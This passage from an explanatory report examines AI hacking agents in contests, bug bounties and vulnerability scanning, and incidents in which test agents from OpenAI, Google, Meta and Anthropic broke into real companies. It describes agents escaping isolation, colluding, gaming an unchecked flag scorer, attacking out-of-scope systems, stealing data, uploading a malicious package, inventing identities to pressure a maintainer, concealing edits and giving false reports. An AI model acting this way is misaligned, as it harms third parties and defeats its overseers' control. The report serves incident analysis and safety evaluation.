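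| Airbnb's contest for technology companies, June 2025 | Claude | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 | Anthropic |
| Dragos OT (industrial control systems), 2025 | CAI | 6th of more than 1,200 | 32 of 34 | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues |
| BSidesSF, 2026 | Veria Labs' agent | 1st of 688, level on points with 15 others | 52 of 52 | Shapira |

Rankings that count every registered team slightly overstate how well the agents did, because many teams never solve a challenge. CAI placed 20th of 403 teams at AI vs. Humans, which is in the top 5%, but only 158 of those teams solved a challenge, and among them CAI was in the top 13%.

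Ranks also depend on when someone checks the scoreboard. CAI was 22nd at Cyber Apocalypse when its developers stopped it after three hours, and 859th when the event ended. At Dragos OT it led after seven hours and finished sixth. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the lower final ranks to planned pauses. That explains the drop at Cyber Apocalypse well, but the one at Dragos OT less well. CAI had stopped scoring there by hour 20, when it ran out of challenges it was likely to solve, and its developers didn't pause it until hour 24. Claude also slowed down at Airbnb's contest, where it solved 13 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, and only two more in the next two days.

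A change of contest could lower an agent's results as much as a change of opponents. Palisade entered Anthropic's Claude Code in AI vs. Humans with little more than instructions for solving capture-the-flag challenges, and it solved 19 of 20 challenges and placed 21st. A week later, at Cyber Apocalypse, it solved 5 of 62 and placed 2,496th. The organizers of AI vs. Humans had chosen challenges that an agent could solve on its own computer. About two-thirds of those at Cyber Apocalypse required the agent to interact with an external machine, which Palisade had not designed its software to do.

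Claude met stranger obstacles in two contests where teams defended a network against live attackers. It placed 10th of 28 and 6th of 9. One server showed everyone who connected an animated aquarium, which filled Claude's context window with text drawings of fish. Claude then summarized the animation, lost track of the login, and never got onto the server.

Agents did much better within a year. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 agent configurations on fresh challenges from a live event. The best would have placed second among the top ten human teams, for $96.32 in model fees. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top 50 of 2,978 teams solved every challenge at picoCTF 2026, a contest for students. The organizers could not see who used AI, but they argue that easier challenges, leaked answers or a stronger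 field would not explain the change.

Entrants' results still differed in harder contests. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that at NeuroGrid, in November 2025, a human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, although the leading AI teams worked three to four times faster. CAI's developers count its first place at NeuroGrid among its victories, but that ranking included only AI teams. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, agents could not solve most challenges at the hardest events, such as hxp and DEF CON, without help.

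Kearns and colleagues also found early signs of poor supervision at picoCTF 2026. Their logs show agents scanning the contest's machines for open services and submitting wrong flags faster than any person could. Some disqualified entrants protested that they had not meant to cheat. Their agents had found fabricated flags on outside websites and submitted them without checking. The evidence is preliminary and comes partly from the entrants' own accounts, but it does show people releasing agents without knowing what the agents would do, in a setting where the worst consequence was disqualification.

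### XBOW on HackerOne

A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in its systems, under published rules about what they may test. In 2025 an agent from the security company XBOW took first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that hosts many such programs. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company tested the agent, first on existing CTF challenges, then on a benchmark of its own, then on open-source projects whose code the agent could read, and finally on live websites with no inside knowledge.

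XBOW filed nearly 1,060 reports. By the time the company published its account, the owners of the systems had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 as real, mostly without fixing them. They had marked 208 reports as duplicates and 209 as "informative", a label for reports that need no action. Another 36 were marked not applicable, most of them closed by XBOW's own team. Most of the remainder awaited a decision. Owners had fixed or accepted about 49% of the reports that had reached an outcome. Counting duplicates, which generally describe real flaws that somebody else reported first, raises the share to 72%. XBOW's statement that program owners confirmed every submission does not fit these figures.

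The skill XBOW's agent had practiced on CTF challenges carried over to live sites, where it found serious flaws of many standard kinds, including one in a widely used product for remote access to company networks. In a contest, the flag settles whether an attack worked. Live sites have no equivalent, so XBOW had to build its own checks, called validators. If the agent reports that a site will run an attacker's script, for example, a separate program opens the page in a browser to see whether the script runs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led this work, told an audience that he hoped he had given them "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" about vulnerabilities, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

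Validators could confirm that a flaw existed, but not that its owner wanted it reported. Many of the 209 "informative" reports went to programs whose rules excluded that kind of flaw or flaws in other companies' software. XBOW had used language models and some manual work to read each program's rules, but still made mistakes. One program removed it because the rules barred automatic scanners. This was a failure to respect scope, which no CTF had tested for.

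People also did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. XBOW's security team reviewed each report before filing it, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools requires. The company's founder said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that "you need to decide what you point it at". HackerOne's leaderboards partly reward the number of flaws found, which favors a system that can scan thousands of sites at once. First place is therefore good evidence that the agent can find flaws at scale, but weaker evidence that it is reliable, since XBOW gives no figures for the sites where the agent found nothing or the drafts its staff rejected.

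### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the organizations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The Mozilla figure is the better evidence because Mozilla owns the code and judged those flaws worth fixing.

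Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating. This is a far better rate than a raw scanner's, but nearly four in ten of the checked warnings were wrong or overstated.

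By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls this "fishy" and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust findings it will not describe. The low number of patches is weak evidence that the reported flaws weren't real, because maintainers had only had a few weeks, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic has a reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but outsiders can't check its figures without those details.

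Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked what he could nearly five months into the project. Anthropic had by then counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 appeared in its public ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched. Garrity doubts the claimed accuracy of about 90% because withdrawals outnumber fixes in the ledger. That comparison is a little unfair, since withdrawing a report takes less time than repairing software, and the 245 withdrawals are only 9% of the ledger. Most of the other reports had no outcome yet, so the ledger neither confirms nor refutes the claimed accuracy.

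The severity ratings are less ambiguous. Where the ledger gave both opinions, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know things that are hard to see in the code, such as whether an attacker could reach the faulty part and whether the project promises to be secure against that kind of input. Of five flaws reported to curl, the file-transfer program that also featured in AIxCC, one was a security flaw, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false.

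Missing context is most burdensome when a volunteer has to supply it. A company that scans its own code has staff who know the code and can discard a bad report in minutes. An open-source maintainer receives a growing number of reports from strangers and has to investigate each one before knowing whether it was worth the time. Anthropic and its contractors took on much of that work by reproducing findings before sending them. This delayed the reports, and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic's report arrived.

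### Use by attackers

XBOW and the Glasswing partners had permission to test their targets, but in mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to hack organizations without permission. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators misled the model about their purpose.

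Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from examining a system to breaking into it and choosing which data to take. The percentage is the agent's share of the work, not its success rate. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so its estimate may leave out human work done elsewhere.

The agent's reports to its operators were often wrong. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. In a CTF the scoring system rejects a false flag at once, but the intruders had to check every claim themselves. Anthropic regards such errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False reports, which also burden maintainers, gave the targets some protection here, although better validators would help an intruder as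 much as they helped XBOW.

A year later the practice had spread. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen these attacks increase in several sectors since September. The attackers were using agent software designed for authorized testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

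The NCSC found that the weaknesses these agents exploited were not new, but that the speed, persistence and price of the attacks had changed. This agrees with the contest results, in which agents were strongest at solving familiar kinds of problem quickly and in parallel. The size of the rise is less certain. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in step with the surge in discovered flaws. The two statements concern different things, and an agency that relies on victims' reports may also see more attacks because more victims report them.

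Attackers may also get more from an unreliable agent than defenders do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Part of the reason is probably that mistakes do more harm to defenders. A defender who lets an agent act on a false finding may shut down a service that people depend on, while an intruder who acts on one loses some time and risks being noticed.

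### Which orders an agent will refuse

How well an agent follows orders in a contest doesn't show which orders it would refuse. The organizer owns the targets and has invited the attack, so every order is legitimate. Suppose one agent will attack anything and another, equally skilled, attacks only systems whose owners have agreed. Both will obey every order in the contest and get the same score, so the score can't show which kind an agent is, no matter how many such contests are run.

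Claude Code, for example, placed 21st at AI vs. Humans in March by following Palisade's instructions. Six months later, the same product followed instructions from the intruders. The rank was fair evidence that Claude Code could do some of a hacker's work, but it did not show whether Claude Code would do that work for a spy.

Contests may even favor less careful agents. An agent that hesitates over a legitimate challenge loses time or points, so developers who want to win have a reason to train or instruct it not to hesitate. A high score then shows that the agent is willing to do offensive work when someone presents it as an exercise. That is useful to know about a tool for professional testers, but it doesn't reduce concerns about misuse.

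It is also difficult for an agent to tell which orders to refuse. A hired tester and an intruder may ask for the same actions against the same software. The tester has permission, but it often exists only in a contract the agent has never seen. XBOW broke a program's rules even though they were public and XBOW's staff were trying to follow them, and an agent whose user is lying has less information than XBOW did.

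### Safeguards around the agent

A developer could answer that contests leave out many of the controls on agents in use. A company that hosts a model can screen requests for signs of misuse, investigate suspicious accounts and close them. A CTF has none of these controls, so an entrant's success there may make the model look more dangerous than the service customers can buy.

The espionage case partly supports this answer. Anthropic noticed the operation because the activity went on for so long, banned accounts as it identified them over the following ten days, and notified affected organizations. It then improved its automated screening. It had earlier disrupted a criminal's use of Claude for a large data-extortion scheme. By September 2026 such work had become routine. In the research catalog Malpedia, an index entry under *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*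 (2025) links 37 labels for tracked groups to Anthropic's misuse report of that month. These cases show that monitoring catches some attackers, but not what share. Several intrusions in the espionage case still succeeded.

Safeguards also vary by customer. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some of them for security professionals, whose work requires things the model would otherwise decline to do. Anyone reporting how a model behaved therefore has to name the service and the type of account as well as the model. When Anthropic described the program in May 2026, it also said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that this was why it was not releasing the model at that time.

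Account monitoring works only where the provider runs the model and knows its customers. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without a provider watching, and a reseller of stolen or illicit access lets strangers use another customer's account. The NCSC named both as sources of the recent attacks. In those cases, the organizations under attack have to detect the agents themselves. According to the NCSC, current agents produce a lot of noticeable network activity, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

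## Test agents at OpenAI, Google and Meta that reached real companies

In the espionage case, people chose the targets and gave the agent its orders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had ordered them to. OpenAI had assigned them a set of hacking exercises in an isolated environment. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have since published long accounts, so we can compare what the test scored with what the agents did while taking it.

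### What ExploitGym measures

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which has 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. In AIxCC, a system could prove a flaw by making a program fail. An agent in ExploitGym starts with the flawed program, an input that triggers the flaw and a short description, and must turn them into an attack that runs the agent's own code on the target. Each target holds a flag that the agent can read only through such an attack.

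To pass a task, an agent must capture the flag by using the flaw it was given. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the first agent did so. In attempts of up to two hours, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but passed only 120 tasks, because it had broken in some other way in the other 90. Claude Mythos Preview passed the most tasks, 157. Wang and colleagues regard such detours as a sign of skill. The detours also show that agents readily leave the intended route when another one leads to the flag.

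The researchers do not have a worked solution for every task, and they warn that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

### Safeguards and dates

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to estimate the most its models could do. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had therefore used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had run them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. With those safeguards on, the test would have measured the safeguards instead of the models' abilities. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent took any action, and the remaining attempts made no progress toward an exploit.

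The tests also ran without monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Measuring maximum ability did not require leaving them off, because a monitor that alerts staff doesn't lower a model's score. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

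The agents got out of isolation, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after an outage and a security investigation |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
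| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face's announcement and informs the company |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings as missed or not acted on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

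### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI gave outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research access to records of the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. About 1,200 made contact with one another, and about 700 of those then joined the attack.

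The tasks these agents were working on suggest a motive. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, though an unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. An agent given an impossible task had no legitimate way to pass and earned nothing by stopping. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to make contact.

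Training had probably made this behavior more likely. In one exercise, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post showing a particular update time, but the website gave it no way to set it. The agent took control of parts of the machine that it had no reason to touch, changed the time, and received a reward for success. OpenAI found that such behavior grew more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. It had not intended to set impossible tasks in training either, but there were too many exercises to check that every one worked.

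Wang and colleagues found that two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often gave up early on the same tasks after judging that the flaw was unusable. They passed only 7 and 12 tasks respectively. Stopping was presumably right in some cases and wrong in others, but it always scored zero. A developer who wants a higher score therefore has a reason to make a model more persistent, and OpenAI had trained its internal model to be very persistent. Impossible tasks helped cause the incident, but probably only in combination with that persistence, the large budgets and the contact among agents.

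### An answer that would have passed

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking its target. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test had no judge to check how they had obtained each one. They did not submit them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected such a judge.

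The agents spent the following days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly as part of this effort, hoping to find clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI first described the attack as a search for solutions to the test. The later explanation fits the evidence better, since OpenAI also found that most of the agents already had the correct flag. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

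OpenAI's scoring would have passed an agent that built the intended exploit, one that merely calculated the flag, and one that broke into another company before submitting the flag. It would have failed an agent that correctly reported that its task was impossible. Every pass on an impossible task is false, so cheating on the 198 unsolved tasks alone could have raised a model's score by 22 percentage points without making it any better at what the test measures. ExploitGym's published rules include the judge to prevent this, but the judge checks only whether the agent used the right flaw, not what else it did.

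The incident also showed that the agents were better at hacking than their score indicated. Agents that had made no legitimate progress on their assigned tasks broke into the live systems of a company with its own security team. Their hacking skill carried over to the open world, as XBOW's did. The score was too low partly because the test was designed to measure agents working alone.

Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues find that they joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents already in contact with others before the attack, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Some refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Another agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent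 with no authority to give permission did so anyway.

### The limits of the outside inquiry

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the material they read dated from July 7 or later. The agreement did not cover the earlier misbehavior in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, or the effectiveness of the safeguards. The investigators couldn't run the internal model themselves. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the investigators state that, except where noted, this did not affect anything important to their conclusions.

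The records included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so AI agents did most of the reading. The investigators spent about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credit on this and used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them but couldn't rule it out. The agents under investigation had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

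These problems affect some findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents closely matches a simple text search of the records, while the account of motives depends much more on the AI reader's judgment. The figures of 198 tasks and 93% come from OpenAI alone, and checking them wasn't part of the investigators' job. The finding about the missing judge is more reliable because both reports describe it and it embarrasses OpenAI.

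### Experiments on cheating in groups

The incident cannot show how the 700 agents would have behaved if they had stayed alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested the influence of peers directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests. An agent that could not complete the task was to write ABORT and explain why. The task resembled an impossible ExploitGym task, but it was harmless and gave the agent an approved way to stop.

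When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a teammate's cheat (34%) cheated too, even though an AI reviewer had rejected 171 of the 172 cheats. Vaid suggests that agents learn a method from any working cheat, even a rejected one, and also treat an accepted cheat as permission.

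Models that behaved similarly without a bad example could behave quite differently with one. When agents could see no accepted cheat, 9% of those running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 17% of those running its GPT-5.6 Terra cheated. With 78 agents in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. After one accepted cheat, the rates were 86% and 58%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any condition and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A developer who had tested these models only in isolation would not have known which to trust in a team.

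Warnings from honest teammates helped if they came early enough. When a team had one cheater whose work carried no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The agent at OpenAI dropped its objections when a peer approved the attack, which fits this pattern, but a single example is weak evidence.

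The exact percentages probably won't hold elsewhere. Fourteen of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and cheating hurt nobody. The ranking of models may also change with the setting. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

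The cheating did not always last. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the next problem. The behavior of lone agents also varied, and 30 of 68 cheated when Vaid told them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Still, the main comparison is controlled, with the same model, rule and kind of problem, and it gives good reason not to infer how an agent will behave in a group from how it behaves alone. Hacking contests that run each agent separately therefore do not test how agents behave together, which matters when a company runs many copies at once.

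### Whether an internal model counts

OpenAI responded in its technical report that the tests were "not reflective of OpenAI's production environments". The model that did most of the work was an internal prototype the company never meant to release, and it ran without the protections that customers get. On this view, the incident is poor evidence about ChatGPT.

In later tests, OpenAI found that using the software and standing instructions from its products could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. It also replayed part of the incident through its automatic review system, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The results with filters in *ExploitGym* are consistent with these findings. Together, these results are better evidence of how often ChatGPT will attack a company than the behavior of an unprotected prototype.

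But the reply is incomplete. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, though customers get it with safeguards. OpenAI calls its measurements of the protections preliminary, and it made them after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into 7 if each agent decided independently, but these agents influenced one another. Even a few attackers could matter, because at several points one agent's discovery let hundreds of others go further.

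It made no difference to Hugging Face that the model was not a product. Once the agents could reach Hugging Face's live systems, they were operating in the open world, whatever OpenAI had intended. Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them, so how models behave without customer safeguards matters in practice. Outside supervision of internal use may also be weaker. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European incident-reporting rules may not apply to the internal model.

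OpenAI does not treat its reply as a full defense and calls the incident a "warning shot". It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also expanding training exercises that reward a model for recognizing a broken task and stopping.

### Google, Meta and METR's tally

*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular was testing Gemini models for Google in May 2026 when an apparent human error in the setup gave the models access to the open internet. The models broke into the servers of three companies and reportedly retrieved no information. Google learned of this at the end of July and judged that it did not have to tell the public, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times,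 2026). It confirmed the incident in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

The Gemini case is weaker evidence of bad conduct than OpenAI's, since the models apparently did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet. They may also have mistaken the companies' servers for part of the exercise. The intrusion was still unauthorized, and the test's instructions did not keep the models to their prepared targets.

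In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that one of Meta's models had entered a real company's systems, and Meta confirmed the incident. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that by September Google had been one of the few AI developers without a disclosed lapse, and that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had also reported incidents.

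METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents, at all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly acted against the intentions of their developers or users, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The count covers more than break-ins, and it gives no rate because nobody has published how many runs the companies carried out or how many they checked afterward.

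METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let outside investigators examine the most serious ones and try to find out why the agents acted as they did. What the public knows now depends heavily on what each company looks for and decides to disclose. In Google's case, the public learned of the break-ins at three companies about four months after they happened.

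## Claude in capture-the-flag exercises connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own test records. Within a day of starting the review on July 23, 2026, Anthropic had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems during a hacking exercise. Anthropic published them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth case became known in August. Claude only had to use a connection that the testers had left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had defeated the isolation around them. Anthropic later replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence, which provided experimental data on why the models went outside the exercise.

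### The instructions and the open network

Irregular, the security firm that was also testing Gemini when Gemini broke into three companies, built all four exercises. Each was a CTF that gave Claude a fictional scenario, a target machine and a flag to retrieve from it. In the instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were online, but neither company knew. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were in scope or where Claude could look for the flag.

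The false statement and the missing scope made each other worse. A player who believes the network is sealed has no reason to ask who owns a machine, since every machine must belong to the exercise. A list of permitted targets would still have helped, because the player could have noticed that a machine was not on it.

As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in the developer's public products. They still had their ordinary safety training. Each worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

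### What each model did

In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had done the most serious damage. The fictional company in its exercise had nearly the same name as a real one. In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble with its intended target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It wrote in its reasoning that the company's systems were real, but this did not make it stop in any of the four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account, and the attack ended only when the company's server stopped responding.

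That run also shows that a contest can understate an agent's abilities. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the prepared target without getting the flag, but it was downloading the real company's user data within about 25 actions of finding the site.

Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected partners, got onto the internet after about 30 actions. It soon decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software, so that the fictional company's computers would install it. Most of the run's nearly 1,900 actions went into getting a PyPI account, and at one point the model looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner exposed its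 credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's database. The model kept going until its time ran out, when it was preparing another package.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. It then scanned about 9,000 addresses, assumed the machines near its old target were other contestants' targets, and broke into one company. It later recognized that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped, the only one of the four to stop for that reason.

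The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target, saw that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but the command for doing so did not work because of another error in the setup. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also found a machine belonging to a third party, collected passwords, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its budget.

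### Why six in 141,006 is not a rate per opportunity

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude *could have* obtained internet access. It found six that had affected outsiders, four by Opus 4.7 and one each by Mythos 5 and the research model. That is about one run in 23,500. This is not the rate at which Claude misbehaves when it has the chance, because the total counts runs in which Claude quickly solved the exercise and never looked past its target the same as runs in which the target had vanished.

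Claude attacked outsiders in six runs, but Anthropic has not published the number of runs in which Claude found the open connection and had some reason to use it. The rate per opportunity would be 10% if there were 60 such runs and 0.1% if there were 6,000. The six runs were also not independent, since four were attempts at the same exercise, which had an unluckily chosen name.

The count was also incomplete. The AI agent Anthropic had used to find the relevant records missed a set of runs that had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling material for METR, and the January incident was among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The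 search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

A rate of seven runs in 481 million would be even less useful, because this kind of incident could not have happened in most of those transcripts. The wider search does provide some assurance that few serious incidents remain undiscovered in Anthropic's records.

### A British test with deliberate internet access

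The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had its own incident in the last week of July. According to its *Incident Report*, the testers deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker.

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of these runs and 17 of the 19 actions AISI cataloged, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one of the maintainers for approval, who refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make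 it look harmless. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, stopped all the runs within an hour, and has found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 43 runs for Mythos 5, which means the model overstepped in 21% of them. Every one of those runs had open internet access, so 21% is much closer to a rate per opportunity than six in 141,006 is. It is also nearly 5,000 times as high.

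That rate still comes from one exercise. In some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, although AISI saw the same behavior in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in only 1 of 35 runs, a difference between the models that would have been unlikely to arise by chance if the runs had been independent.

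AISI's case makes it harder to blame the misbehavior on a false statement about the network, because AISI meant its agents to go online. AISI hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. AISI also can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

Mythos 5 behaved worse in AISI's test than in Anthropic's exercise. AISI found cooperation between agents and an attempt at concealment, and Anthropic found neither in its own four incidents. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behavior in AISI's test severe.

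### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). It argued that the models were obedient but misinformed. They were told to capture a flag and assured that they were offline, and such exercises often include realistic details, so they "arguably reasonably" mistook real systems for simulated ones.

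One passage in the record of Mythos 5's run did not fit this account well. The model noticed that PyPI looked real and reasoned that, if it was, uploading the package would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It never seriously reconsidered. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

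The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system by showing each result it had received from its tools, without context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled only three results, about 1%, as real. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question of whether the system was real for the other 27%.

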